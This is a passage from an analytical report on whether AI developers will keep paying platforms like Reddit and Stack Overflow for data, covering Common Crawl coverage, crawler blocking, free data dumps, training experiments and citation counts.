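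The assumption that nobody can negotiate is more realistic for hundreds of thousands of separate authors than for Reddit, which can license billions of posts in one contract. Gans himself allows that negotiation may be possible for retrieval, the technique behind grounding.

*Market Design for AI* assumes that sales take place and that a single AI company sets the prices. If copying is free, the price is zero and creators make no effort. Strong copyright produces a positive price, but the company still pays too little because creators have nobody else to sell to. The most original creators then make only about half the effort that would be best for society, compared with about 79% in a large market of creators who all follow the same conventions. The paper proposes an intermediary that bargains for all the creators together and subsidises original work.

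People on forums don't behave like these creators, since they wrote 26 billion Reddit posts and comments without pay. The result about buyer power is more relevant, because Reddit also depends on a few large customers. The paper also notes in a footnote that a company free to copy existing content might still contract for future content, to give people a reason to produce it. Such a contract would pay for new text, so it could survive a ruling that made old text free to copy.

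Luo, Manzoor and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement*, assume that suppliers can withdraw their data. Two creators, one better than the other, sell through a platform that also sells AI-generated content trained on their work. If one leaves, the AI loses her data, as it might when a renewable licence expires or new content stops arriving. When the platform pays nothing for training, it must protect the weaker creator's sales to stop her leaving. When it has to pay, it raises the price of human-made content and lets her sales fall to zero, because her share of the AI revenue is enough to keep her. Both creators earn more and consumers are worse off, although the AI is no better or cheaper.

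The model fits a stock photography site better than a forum, but something similar could happen between Google and Reddit. If Google needs new Reddit posts and pays nothing for them, it has some reason to send Reddit enough visitors to keep the forums busy. It would have less reason to do so if a licence fee kept Reddit supplying posts.

### Have the courts already tested it?

If licences are mainly insurance against lawsuits, court rulings in developers' favour should reduce what they pay. In 2025 two federal judges accepted fair use defences for training on books, though one excluded pirated copies. Yet Reddit's non-advertising revenue, which includes data licensing, was 35% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier.

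A defender of the insurance view can reply that Reddit's main contracts are older than those rulings. Google signed early in 2024, and fees agreed then reflect the risks that developers saw at the time. But old contracts explain the 35% growth only if their fees were due to rise. Otherwise, some of the growth probably came from new buyers or new uses, as Huffman claims, or from something other than data. The renewals, which an analyst on the July call expected early in 2027, will test the insurance view better than this growth does.

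### The facts in dispute

Someone who accepted all the reasoning so far could still expect the trade either to last or to end, depending on the answers to six questions:

- **How much platform text do the free archives hold, and how recent is it?** If they have most threads up to last month, the feed's main advantage is in grounding.
- **How much worse is a model without the text that only the platform can supply?** A small loss would leave legal protection as the main thing for sale.
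- **Can platforms keep out developers who don't pay?** If not, even new posts come close to Gans' case of content that is already available.
- **Do the fees cover the visits and contributors that platforms lose because of the deals?** Strong demand won't save the trade if selling costs more than it earns.
- **Which kinds of copying will courts allow?** Rulings on training could differ from rulings on scraping or on answers that reproduce posts.
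- **Will governments step in?** They could require payment, permit copying, or set the price through compulsory licensing, which would let developers use text without the owner's consent for a fixed fee.

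## How much platform text Common Crawl holds

Common Crawl copies billions of pages, but few of them come from Reddit or Stack Overflow. In December 2025 its crawler captured 4.3 million pages from Wikipedia's domain and at most 77,909 from either of those two sites. Developers can find far more of both sites' content in other free files released by researchers, volunteers and Stack Overflow itself.

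### From a web address to a monthly file

Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, works from a database of web addresses that had about 25 billion entries in August 2023. For *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (2024), Baack interviewed the foundation's director and main crawl engineer to learn how it chooses which addresses to crawl.

Common Crawl first scores each domain by its harmonic centrality, which measures how few links separate it from the rest of the web. Every domain that links to it adds 1 to the score, every domain two links away adds a half, and so on. A high score makes a domain more likely to be in the crawl and raises the number of its pages that CCBot will take, though CCBot never takes a whole site, not even Wikipedia. Each page starts with its domain's score and gains points if CCBot has never fetched it or hasn't done so recently. Common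 Crawl then adjusts the cut-off score until it fills the month's quota.

Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, reads a site's robots.txt before fetching any pages. A site can block it with two lines in that file, one naming CCBot and one disallowing every page, according to Common Crawl's instructions to site owners. The BBC blocks CCBot this way. The July 2026 crawl held three records from bbc.com out of 2.14 billion pages, according to Search Engine Journal's *Common Crawl Published A Manual For Being Visible To AI* (2026).

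If the site allows it, CCBot saves a page's HTML, the code a browser uses to build the page. It keeps up to 5 mebibytes of each page (1 before March 2025) and rarely saves images. It doesn't run the page's scripts, so if a long thread loads its later replies as the reader scrolls, the archived copy will lack those replies.

Common Crawl publishes its crawls in several formats, including raw pages and plain text. It also publishes an index of every address captured, which anyone can search without downloading the archive. Since April 2026, it has mirrored some crawls on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

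Common Crawl's *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) describes the latest release, which the foundation's crawler, CCBot, collected between November 6 and 19. The foundation published it on November 23, when its newest text was four days old. A thread that began on November 20 could appear in the next crawl at the earliest, and CCBot might not collect it even then.

### A shrinking monthly sample

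The November crawl has 2.2 billion pages, fewer than the three to five billion a month usually quoted for the archive. Only 768 million of the addresses were new to Common Crawl. Common Crawl (2023) and Vaughan (2024), of the foundation's staff, give the same statistics for two older crawls:

| Crawl | Pages | New addresses | Registered domains | Plain text, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2023 | 3.1 billion | 1.0 billion | 35 million | 8.69 TiB |
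| June 2024 | 2.7 billion | 945 million | 41.4 million | 7.56 TiB |
| November 2026 | 2.2 billion | 768 million | 34.2 million | 6.03 TiB |

The uncompressed size of the whole crawl barely changed, from 390 tebibytes (TiB, about 1.1 trillion bytes each) in 2023 to 382 TiB in 2026, because the average stored page grew. But the plain text, which is the part used to train language models, shrank by 31%.

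Common Crawl sets its own quota, so this doesn't prove that websites are blocking it. The foundation's director told Baack that a crawl ten times larger would include lower-ranked pages and "more junk".

A page missing from one month's crawl may still be in the archive. Common Crawl (2026) explained in July that CCBot revisits pages less and less often if they seldom change. An old forum thread that no longer gets replies is one such page. To measure how much of a site the archive holds, a researcher would have to combine many crawls, remove the duplicates, and find out how many pages the site has.

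Three of the foundation's engineers have tried to estimate coverage from the crawls themselves by adapting a method that ecologists use to count fish (Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano, 2026, *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*). An ecologist marks the fish in one catch, releases them, and checks how many turn up in the next. The fewer marked fish in the second catch, the larger the estimated population. On the web, though, an address can be missing from the second crawl either because CCBot skipped it or because the page no longer exists.

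Their model separates the two causes. Each crawl takes a fraction *c* of the addresses it could reach, and a fraction *α* of those addresses survives until the next crawl. The share of one crawl that reappears *t* crawls later is then

**overlap = c × αᵗ**

Suppose 45% of a crawl's addresses reappear in the next crawl and 40.5% in the one after (invented figures). Dividing 40.5% by 45% gives a survival rate of 0.9, and dividing 45% by 0.9 gives a coverage of 50%.

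The engineers checked this with a second measurement, the number of different addresses that accumulate over a run of crawls. If every domain behaved alike, both measurements would give the same *c* and *α*. In data from 51 crawls between 2020 and 2025 they did not. The engineers got them to agree much better by assuming that a fraction *κ* of domains is permanent and appears in every crawl:

**overlap = κ + (1 − κ) × c × αᵗ**

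Here *c* and *α* describe only the domains outside that permanent core. Both measurements then give a *κ* of about 0.4, so roughly 40% of the domains CCBot can reach are in every crawl, while the others appear in only some crawls.

That is useful to someone running a crawler, but it is weak evidence of how much Reddit text the archive holds. The study counts a domain as present if CCBot took a single page from it, so a site could belong to the permanent core even if the archive held ten of its threads and lacked ten million others. Common Crawl's *Measuring what the crawler sees*, a November 2026 post about the study, defines "reach" as only what the crawler could have fetched under its configuration, so pages that robots.txt puts off limits don't lower the coverage figure.

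The engineers also applied the model to individual pages in an archive of German academic websites, where the permanent core was only about 6%. That archive covers different sites and uses a different kind of crawler, so the figure can't be applied directly to Common Crawl, but it suggests that individual pages come and go much more than domains do.

### What survives the filters

Most developers train on a version of the archive that someone else has filtered. The usual steps, according to Baack, are to keep one language, drop pages that contain listed words or fail simple rules, score the rest with a classifier (a small model trained to recognise good text), and delete duplicates.

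Some of these rules remove a lot of forum text. When Google made C4, an early filtered version of one 2019 crawl, it threw out any page containing a curly bracket, because curly brackets usually mean computer code. That rule removes many programming questions along with their answers.

FineWeb, which Hugging Face released in 2024, is larger and more carefully filtered. Hugging Face started from 96 crawls, removed addresses on a blocklist, and extracted the main text from the raw HTML. It then kept pages that a language detector judged to be English, applied quality rules, and removed near-duplicates within each crawl, which left about 15 trillion tokens. One rule drops a page if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters, so it could easily drop a thread of mostly one-line replies. Hugging Face has kept the set current, adding six 2025 crawls in July of that year, according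 to Search Engine Journal.

Reddit has also influenced which pages from other websites these training sets include. The research group EleutherAI filtered Common Crawl for the Pile, its 2020 training collection, with a classifier. As examples of good writing, the classifier used pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted at least three times. Nobody paid for this use of Reddit users' judgement.

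Baack's research for the Mozilla Foundation is still the standard count of how widely developers used Common Crawl. Of 47 text-generating models published between 2019 and October 2023, at least 30, or 64%, trained on some filtered version of the archive. Common Crawl supplied more than 80% of the tokens in GPT-3's training collection. Other accounts give 60%, which is its share of the tokens sampled during training. That share is lower because OpenAI drew on its smaller sources more often than their size would suggest.

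These numbers are dated because the leading developers stopped publishing their training mixtures around 2023. Several of them, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, also run their own crawlers. Open projects still depend on Common Crawl and disclose that they use it. For companies that can afford a licence from Reddit, the archive may matter less as a source than as a reminder of how much a crawler can collect for free.

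### The spread of refusals

Longpre, Mahari and colleagues published the best-known audit of crawler restrictions, *Consent in Crisis*, in July 2024. They traced changes to robots.txt files and terms of service across about 14,000 web domains used in three popular training sets, including C4. In one year, robots.txt restrictions had come to cover about 5% of all tokens in C4 and 28% of those from the most important and actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted crawling of 45% of C4.

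The gap between 5% and 28% matters for platforms because an average over the whole web hides what the big sites are doing. Most websites are small, and their owners never edit robots.txt. Two other counts show the same pattern. In an early count, Common Crawl found that only 1.8% of about 20 million robots.txt files named CCBot, while Calvano (2025), in *AI Bots and Robots.txt*, found that almost 21% of the 1,000 most popular sites had rules for GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler. The counts cover different crawlers and dates, and a rule can grant access as well as refuse it, but neither is likely to explain so large a gap.

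Sites have continued to refuse crawlers since the audit. PADAS Lab's *Different annual statistics of the Common Crawl robots.txt web archives* reports that sites increasingly block both CCBot and GPTBot. By 2026, about 492,000 sites named CCBot in their robots.txt files, and about 95% of those mentions blocked it, according to figures Search Engine Journal took from the HTTP Archive, a project that tracks how websites are built.

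Some of these site owners didn't choose to block Common Crawl and may never have heard of it. Since July 2025, Cloudflare, which relays traffic between many websites and their visitors, has blocked AI crawlers by default on new domains it serves. Some plugins also add their own blocklists.

These figures describe permission for future crawls. C4 still contains every token it had in 2019, including text from publishers that now refuse CCBot.

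### Reddit and Stack Overflow in the index

From about June 25, 2024, Reddit's robots.txt disallowed all crawlers from the entire site (Willison, 2024), although Google's testing tool appeared to receive a different file. Common Crawl was then in the last two days of its June crawl, so that was probably the last crawl that could have collected many Reddit threads.

Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow, instead announced that it would show its normal robots.txt to crawlers on Cloudflare's list of verified bots and a refusal to all others. Whether CCBot may crawl the network therefore depends on Cloudflare's list.

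Common Crawl publishes a list of the 500 domains with the most captures in each crawl. The December 2025 list does not include reddit.com, stackoverflow.com or stackexchange.com. The last domain on the list had 77,909 captures, so each of the three had at most that many, which is less than 0.004% of the crawl.

The true number of captures for Reddit is probably far lower than 77,909. If CCBot treats Reddit's robots.txt as it treats the BBC's, the count will be closer to three. Stack Overflow's count is harder to estimate, but even if all 77,909 captures were question pages, they would cover about 0.3% of its more than 24 million questions. Twelve such crawls with no repeated pages would cover less than 4%.

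These are upper limits for one crawl after the restrictions began, so they can't show how far the numbers fell. Common Crawl warns that popular domains tend to be underrepresented because CCBot is designed to avoid overloading their servers, so Reddit's share of the archive may never have matched its size. Counting the Reddit addresses in the index for each crawl from 2023 and 2024 would show whether and how far the numbers fell. The foundation has also kept the robots.txt files from every crawl since 2016, as a contributor to its mailing list noted in *Inquiry Regarding Missing Websites in Common Crawl* (2025), so a researcher could match any fall to the day the rules changed.

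The same list includes plenty of user-generated text from other sites. Blogspot, Google's blog-hosting service, had 19.4 million captures, and Fandom, which hosts fan-written encyclopedias, had 1.4 million. CSDN, a Chinese site for programmers, had nearly 100,000, and the question-and-answer site Answers.com had about 96,000, both more than Stack Overflow. This somewhat supports Skrenta's claim that other people are saying the same things on other sites, at least for common questions.

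### The other free copies

The Pushshift files are a much better source of old Reddit posts than Common Crawl. Pushshift started out copying Reddit through Reddit's API and giving the results to researchers. By April 2019 it had collected 651 million posts and 5.6 billion comments. Reddit cut off Pushshift's access in May 2023 for breaking the API terms and later restored it only for moderators. By then the files had spread through file-sharing networks, where volunteers have added data from later months.

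These files are also easier to use than archived web pages. Each comment is a separate record with its score and a pointer to the comment it answers, so a developer can rebuild a thread without extracting it from HTML. The legal drawback is that neither Reddit nor the people who wrote the posts licensed the files for training. The files can also contain posts that their authors have since deleted, which a paying customer would have to stop using.

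Stack Exchange, which runs Stack Overflow, has for years released official dumps of its sites for free. These are complete downloads of the public questions, answers and comments, along with much of the voting data. Everything in them carries the users' Creative Commons licence, which allows commercial reuse but requires anyone who shares an adaptation to use the same terms. EleutherAI included a Stack Exchange dump in the Pile.

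In July 2024 the company moved the dumps from the Internet Archive, a nonprofit digital library, to its own site. To download one, users now had to log in and agree that the file was not for training a large language model. Anyone who passed it on for that purpose could lose access to future downloads. But the company can't withdraw the Creative Commons licence on its users' posts, and volunteers soon reposted the files elsewhere. It is unsettled whether training a model counts as adapting the text, which would trigger the duty to credit authors.

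The dumps give AI developers less reason to buy Stack Overflow's paid feed. Votes and accepted answers are among the most useful things in the feed, and most of that information is free for old questions. But the dumps come out only about once a quarter, and they come with no promise that the company won't object to their use.

Reddit has been restricting the remaining free ways to get its text. In August 2025 it limited the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which saves copies of web pages, to saving Reddit's homepage. 9to5Mac pointed out that a year earlier Reddit had named the Internet Archive among the good-faith users it would not block.

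### The dispute over removal

Publishers have found it harder to remove old text from Common Crawl than to block the collection of new text. In a November 2025 investigation for The Atlantic, Reisner reported that publishers who asked Common Crawl to remove their articles received encouraging replies. Common Crawl told one publisher that the removal was 50% complete, then 70%, then 80%. Reisner found no sign that anyone had altered the archive's content files since 2016. Common Crawl, which says it can't edit those files, denied misleading publishers.

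The Common Crawl Foundation now keeps a public register of opt-out requests. It says it is committed to honouring legitimate ones and will update the register as more arrive. A developer could use the register to drop the listed publishers' pages before training, but the register doesn't force anyone to do so. Deleting a page from Common Crawl also wouldn't delete it from C4, FineWeb or the copies of these datasets that people have already downloaded.

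Reisner also wrote about the foundation's donors. Gil Elbaz, who founded Common Crawl after leaving Google, paid for nearly all of it for about fifteen years, and around the time of GPT-3 it had one employee. In 2023 Anthropic and OpenAI each gave $250,000. Both companies benefit if the archive stays large, so a publisher that wants its articles removed has reason to be uncomfortable with their donations.

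The donations probably don't explain the policy, because Common Crawl already argued publicly in 2011, when Elbaz was still funding it, that it might be wrong to remove even spam, since somebody building a spam filter would need it. Its director told Baack in 2023 that "ripping pages out of the internet" was the wrong way to change what a model does, and that whoever used the data should do any filtering.

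### Old posts and new ones

The free copies of Reddit are mostly old, and the site has grown substantially since 2023. In the prospectus for its public share offering in early 2024, Reddit reported more than 1 billion posts and more than 16 billion comments through the end of 2023. In October 2026, it reported more than 27 billion posts and comments in total.

**Share written since the end of 2023 = (27 − 17) ÷ 27 = 37%**

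The published figures are all minimums, so the true share could be between about 30% and 39%. A developer with a complete copy of Reddit from the end of 2023 would therefore lack roughly a third of everything ever posted there. If people posted at an even pace over the period, about 30% of the total has appeared since June 2024, when Reddit began disallowing all crawlers in its robots.txt.

Reddit has been adding about a billion posts and comments a quarter. At that rate, by about the middle of 2028 the site will hold more text written since the start of 2024 than from all earlier years. By contrast, Stack Overflow's users now ask so few questions that a dump several years old still contains most of what the site has to sell.

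The calculation counts all posts equally, so a one-word reply or an advertisement written by a bot counts as much as a thousand-word account of a kidney transplant. The ten billion newer items may include more machine-written text than the older ones, since chatbots had become common by the time they were posted. But they also include the only discussion on Reddit of products, laws and software that didn't exist in 2023. A developer could measure how useful the newer items are by training one model with them and another without them.

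## How much a model loses without the withheld text

Nobody has published that comparison for Reddit. In the closest experiments, researchers train models with and without the pages of websites that now refuse AI crawlers. If both models do equally well, those pages add little, so the first part of the price ceiling (the value of the licensed text over the best free text) is small, at least for pretraining.

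### Removing the sites that opt out

*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) compares two models trained on full and filtered versions of FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational pages from FineWeb. The filtered version leaves out every page from sites whose robots.txt files blocked AI crawlers in January 2025, which cut the number of tokens by 8%. Each model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and was trained on 100 billion tokens.

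On ten tests of general knowledge and common sense, the model trained on the full set averaged 42.5% and the one trained on the filtered set averaged 42.8%. A third model, also trained without text from 1,158 news publishers, averaged 42.6%.

Tests on such small models can easily miss a loss. The filtered model is ahead only because of one test, Winogrande, in which a model has to work out which of two things a pronoun refers to. The filtered model scored 57.5% and the full-set model 52.2%, while guessing would give 50%. Without that test, the full-set model is ahead by 0.3 points. On another test, which has five possible answers, both models scored about 20%, which is no better than chance, so missing text couldn't have lowered the score much.

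The full-set model did better on some harder factual questions, namely those about facts taken from tables and lists and those testing whether it resisted false claims written to fool a model. The researchers also took a filtered model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens and trained it on another 100 billion, with or without the withheld pages from one field. Adding nine medical sites raised its score on PubMedQA, a test of biomedical research, from 61.4% to 63.0%, and its score on a set of public health and science claims from 44.5% to 46.9%. Adding news sites or maths and science sites made no consistent difference, but any effect would have been harder to see because they supplied only 1 billion and 1.4 billion tokens respectively, compared with about 10 billion from the medical sites.

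The maths and science group included stackexchange.com. Adding the group back left the model's score on school science questions unchanged at 90.0%, but this is little evidence about the value of Stack Overflow, because people don't generally use it for school science. Fan and colleagues also say that models of this size can't reliably test the reasoning that maths and science need.

They think republished copies explain why losing the newspapers did so little harm. After filtering, the share of documents containing a 50-word passage from the New York Times fell by only a quarter. For stackexchange.com it fell by 35%, and most of the passages that remained were text its users had quoted from elsewhere, such as a poem by Edgar Allan Poe. Forum answers seem to have fewer verbatim copies on other sites than news stories do, though another site may still give the same advice in different words.

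The experiment only approximates the choice a developer faces. It removed old pages that the archives still hold, which exaggerates the loss. But neither model was trained on posts that crawlers had never been able to copy, which are the ones a platform can still withhold. *Apertus* (2025) describes applying the same kind of filter to the training text of an open model whose project leaders also worked on the Fan study. The filter removed more tokens from English than from other languages.

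The sites that refuse crawlers also differ systematically from the rest of the web. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) cites a finding that 60.0% of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file disallow at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. The free web could therefore become less reliable even if it shrinks only slightly.

*The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024), a Norwegian study, found a larger loss. It compared models with 7 billion parameters trained on 40 billion words without publishers' books and newspapers, or on 82 billion words with them. The larger collection improved results by 6.7% on average. But the difference was very small when the researchers started from Mistral 7B, which had already been trained mainly on English text.

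Far less text exists in Norwegian than in English, and the publishers' material made up a much bigger share of the total than the 8% that Fan's team removed. Withheld text seems to help a developer more when the developer has little else on the subject. Reddit as a whole might barely change a model's average score, while a single forum about a rare disease could greatly improve its answers to the few questions that depend on it.

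### Models trained only on openly licensed text

In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) went further and used only text that was in the public domain or under an open licence, which lets anyone use, change and share it for any purpose. They gathered eight terabytes from 30 sources, including research papers, government documents and computer code. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models called Comma, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion.

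The table compares the first Comma with two 2023 models of similar size trained on unlicensed text, and with the more recent Qwen3. Scores are percentages.

| | Comma | Llama 1 | MPT | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 1 trillion | 1 trillion | 1 trillion | 36 trillion |
| Average of 11 tests | 54.7 | 53.4 | 54.3 | 71.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 42.4 | 34.8 | 30.2 | 77.0 |
| HumanEval (programming, ten attempts) | 36.5 | 19.9 | 27.3 | 94.5 |
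| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 62.6 | 76.2 | 77.6 | 77.0 |
| PIQA (practical physical tasks) | 70.8 | 77.2 | 77.3 | 78.2 |

The second Comma averaged 57.4%, ahead of Llama 2 at 55.8% and behind DeepSeek's model at 58.8%, all with the same amount of training.

So open text was enough to match the models of 2023, but it's unclear whether it could match a current one. Qwen3 trained on 36 times as much text, so comparing it with Comma can't separate the effect of licensing from the effect of volume. After filtering, the Common Pile holds only about 460 billion tokens. The first Comma model trained on many of its sources six times, and the second trained on some of them up to 16 times.

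Comma's weak results are the most relevant to Reddit. Kandpal and colleagues point to research linking HellaSwag scores to personal blogs, tutorials, and text about hobbies and sports, all of which are scarce in the Common Pile. Reddit has a lot of this text, but so does the ordinary web. When the team trained smaller models on equal amounts of text, the one trained on FineWeb scored 48.2% on HellaSwag, compared with 39.9% for the one trained on Comma's data. A developer willing to use crawled pages can therefore close much of this gap for free. One that insists on permission can't do this, so it would have more reason to buy a licence from Reddit.

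Comma also used forum text. Free dumps from Stack Exchange, which includes Stack Overflow, supplied 13.5% of its training tokens. The team had trained small models on one large source at a time to see which were worth repeating, and it gave Stack Exchange the maximum of six repeats. Comma's programming scores are therefore partly evidence for the value of Stack Overflow's text.

*Anchored Decoding* (2026) introduces TinyComma, a model with 1.8 billion parameters trained on the Common Pile. It performs better than other open models of its size, but worse than the larger Comma models and models trained on unlicensed text. *The German Commons* (2025) provides a similar collection, with 154 billion tokens of openly licensed German text.

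*GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) describes a Dutch-first collection with a stricter standard for what is safe to use. The collection excludes text under "share-alike" licences such as Stack Exchange's, because a model trained on such text might count as an adaptation and have to carry the same terms. A commercial developer with the same concern would have to avoid the free dumps, and might pay Stack Overflow for a contract that removed the problem.

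### Tests of forum text on its own

Few experiments isolate the effect of forum text. One is in *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's technical report on an open model. The researchers chose Reddit forums on academic subjects and had one of OpenAI's models rewrite the posts and replies as multiple-choice questions. They then trained a partly trained model on 10 billion more tokens, half from these questions and half from web pages. It scored 3 points higher on MMLU than a model that received only web pages.

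MMLU is a multiple-choice test, so the model may simply have benefited from practice with the format. In a rough check from the same report, questions and answers that another model had generated from ordinary web pages raised scores on non-science multiple-choice tests by 1.9 points, and the Reddit questions raised them by just over 2. The two experiments used slightly different baselines, but the results are close enough to suggest that most of the gain came from the quiz format.

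*WorldPM* (2025) compares three forums as sources of post-training data. For each of Stack Exchange, Reddit and Quora, it used 800,000 pairs of answers to train a model to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Developers use such predictions to steer chatbots towards better replies. The model trained on Stack Exchange clearly did best on every test set, and was also the best of the three at predicting preferences on other sites. This supports the claim that Stack Overflow's ranked answers are worth more than their volume suggests. It is weaker support for the price of the feed, because the dumps include much of the old voting data.

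Free web archives can also become more useful without any new text. In *Organize the Web* (2025), researchers sorted crawled pages by topic and format and changed their proportions in the training mix. This raised the average score of a model with about 1 billion parameters from 51.6% to 54.6%. That 3-point gain is larger than the change Fan's team saw on general tests after removing the withheld sites. Each such improvement raises the standard that a paid feed has to beat.

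### Text written by machines

Synthetic data already makes up a large part of some training mixes. Between pretraining and post-training, Olmo 3 was trained on 100 billion tokens, about 57% of which came from sources that the paper *Olmo 3* labels synthetic.

Synthetic text helped most in maths. The model scored 18.5 points higher on a test of competition problems after training on a mix of ordinary web text and maths web pages that another model had rewritten. General knowledge was harder to improve this way. The researchers tried five kinds of synthetic text from a collection called Nemotron and kept only the questions and answers, because the other four did worse than natural web pages.

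Much of this synthetic text is based on something a person wrote, such as a Wikipedia article or a Reddit thread, so it lets a developer get more out of one copy of Reddit.

Some new forum posts are machine-written too. Liu (2026), in *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange*, counted how often 56 words that language models overuse appeared in 3.8 million answers posted from 2019 to 2024. Their use rose about 14% above the earlier trend, even though many of the sites had announced rules against AI-generated answers. Compared with similar words, the rise was about 29% on the third of sites where people edited answers least and zero where they edited most.

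A developer paying for fresh human writing would want to know how much of it a model could have produced, and that share evidently differs a lot between sites. Word counts can't show which answers came from a chatbot, though, and Liu doesn't claim that editing keeps chatbot answers out.

### Is public text running out?

If developers have used up the free text, they should pay more for whatever is left. In *Will we run out of data?*, published by the research group Epoch AI in June 2024, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated the stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for quality and for how many times a model can usefully be trained on the same text. If the trend at the time continued, developers would use all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032.

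An earlier version of Epoch's forecast predicted that developers would run out of high-quality text in 2026. According to Fortune (2024), Epoch moved the date later partly because developers had learned to get more from their existing data, including by training on the same sources several times. Epoch still publishes the 2026–2032 range, and the AI Index, an annual survey of the field, repeats it, as Data Stewards notes.

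The first year of that range is nearly over. Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens would be about 12% of Epoch's stock, and more than twice the 15 trillion that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas call the "data wall". The leading American developers don't say how much text they use, so outsiders can't tell how close they are to the limit. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* rejects the framing and points out that developers built almost all of these models from the public web, which is only one source of data.

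Reddit, like Stack Overflow, is too small to relieve a shortage. If we guess that its 27 billion posts and comments average 50 tokens each, they total about 1.4 trillion tokens, less than 0.5% of Epoch's estimate. Scarcity might still raise the price of each token.

### How often chatbots cite Reddit

The models in these experiments couldn't look anything up, so the results don't cover grounding, where a live feed has its biggest advantage over an archive. The nearest public evidence is how often AI answers cite Reddit. Most of these counts come from companies that sell software or advice to brands wanting to appear in AI answers, and those companies get more business when the sources seem important and changeable.

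Ahrefs, a search analytics company, found Reddit in 5.5% of Google's AI Overviews, more than any other source, according to Axios' *Brands turn to Reddit as AI makes it impossible to ignore* (2025). Peec AI analysed 30 million sources in March 2026 and ranked Reddit first or second on all five AI services it tested. A director at the advertising agency Tinuiti wrote in Search Engine Land that, for questions from likely buyers, Reddit's share of citations grew by at least 73% between October 2025 and January 2026. The agency also found that no single source came top everywhere.

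Promptwatch, another tracking company, then found that Reddit's share of ChatGPT's search citations fell from 3.83% between mid-July and early August 2026 to 0.52% by the middle of August. It couldn't rule out a fault in its data collection. Over the same period, Reddit's citations fell by 31% in Google's AI Mode and 11% in AI Overviews. Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026) reported that Reddit said the change had no meaningful effect on its business because chatbots send it little traffic.

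OpenAI was a Reddit customer, so a licence evidently doesn't guarantee citations. A citation also doesn't prove that the developer used the licensed feed, since the same page could have come from a search engine.

The figures also depend heavily on method. AI Productivity's *AI Chatbots Cite Reddit 17-44% of the Time in Browsers* describes a test in which Anthony Lee put 120 requests for product recommendations to several chatbots. In a web browser, 17% to 44% of the answers cited Reddit, but none did when he sent the requests to ChatGPT and Perplexity through their APIs. The type of question matters too. BrightEdge's *Reddit Citation Patterns in AI Search* attributes nearly a third of ChatGPT's Reddit citations to how-to questions.

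Even a perfect count would measure how often chatbots use Reddit's text, not how much it improves their answers. A chatbot that lost access to Reddit would cite something else, and the answer might be nearly as good. If people had compared ChatGPT's answers from before and after the August drop without knowing which were which, their ratings would have been better evidence of the text's value than any of these percentages.

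### What no public experiment has measured

No public experiment has measured how much a licensed feed improves a leading model. Nobody has published a comparison of a large model given the free copies of Reddit with one given those copies plus the feed. Nor has anyone shown how much worse a chatbot's answers get when it can't fetch new Reddit posts, or how much training on posts written since 2023 helps.

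The existing tests may also be too coarse to determine the price. Suppose a developer earns $30 billion a year from its models. A licence at $60 million a year, the fee Google reportedly pays Reddit, would pay for itself if it raised that revenue by 0.2%, ignoring the cost of serving the extra customers. Fan's two models differed by 5 points on Winogrande alone, apparently by luck. Noise of that size could easily hide an improvement worth $60 million, so finding no difference on a small model can't establish whether a licence would pay for itself or be worth nothing.

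Google and OpenAI can run the missing experiments privately, because they have the feed, the archives and the large models. Reddit can't test its text inside their products. So when the contracts come up for renewal, Google and OpenAI may know much better than Reddit what the feed is worth.

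## Whether a platform can keep out developers who do not pay

Google and OpenAI would have little reason to pay for Reddit's new posts, however useful, if they could take them for free. But a developer that takes them must get past the platform's barriers and may then have to defend itself in court. The price ceiling therefore includes the collection costs and expected legal costs that a developer avoids by paying. A platform that raises either cost can charge more.

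### Files that crawlers can ignore

The robots.txt convention dates from 1994 and carries no penalty for crawlers that ignore it. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards, formalised the convention in 2022 and stated that the rules are not a form of access authorisation. A crawler's operator also chooses the name it reports, so a rule that disallows GPTBot does not stop a crawler that identifies itself as Chrome.

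In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025), Kim, Bock and colleagues at Duke University varied the robots.txt rules on their institution's websites and tracked whether 130 self-declared bots complied over 40 days. Bots were less likely to obey stricter rules, and some kinds, including AI search crawlers, rarely checked robots.txt. TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge bots, reported that the share of AI bot requests ignoring robots.txt rose from 3.3% in the last quarter of 2024 to about 13% in the second quarter of 2025. TollBit gains customers when publishers worry about bots, but it can only count the bots it recognises, so the true share could be higher.

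Some companies openly ignore robots.txt. Perplexity uses one crawler to build its search index and another program to fetch a page when a user asks about it. The company says in its documentation that the second program generally ignores robots.txt because a user requested the page. This exception covers grounding, where fresh posts matter most.

Really Simple Licensing (RSL) lets a site state terms for crawlers as well as refuse them. It launched in September 2025 with Reddit, Yahoo and Quora among its backers, and more than 1,500 organisations had endorsed it by the time version 1.0 came out that December. A line in robots.txt points to a second file that lists the site's terms in a form software can read. A site might allow ordinary search for free, charge for each page crawled, or charge each time an AI answer draws on a page. A nonprofit called the RSL Collective offers to negotiate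 and collect fees for its members, much as music societies do for songwriters.

RSL could help small forums, which can't each hire a lawyer to negotiate with OpenAI. But no leading AI developer had agreed to pay under RSL when it launched, and a crawler can ignore a site's payment terms as easily as it can ignore a request not to crawl. RSL mainly makes it harder for a developer to claim it didn't know the site wanted payment.

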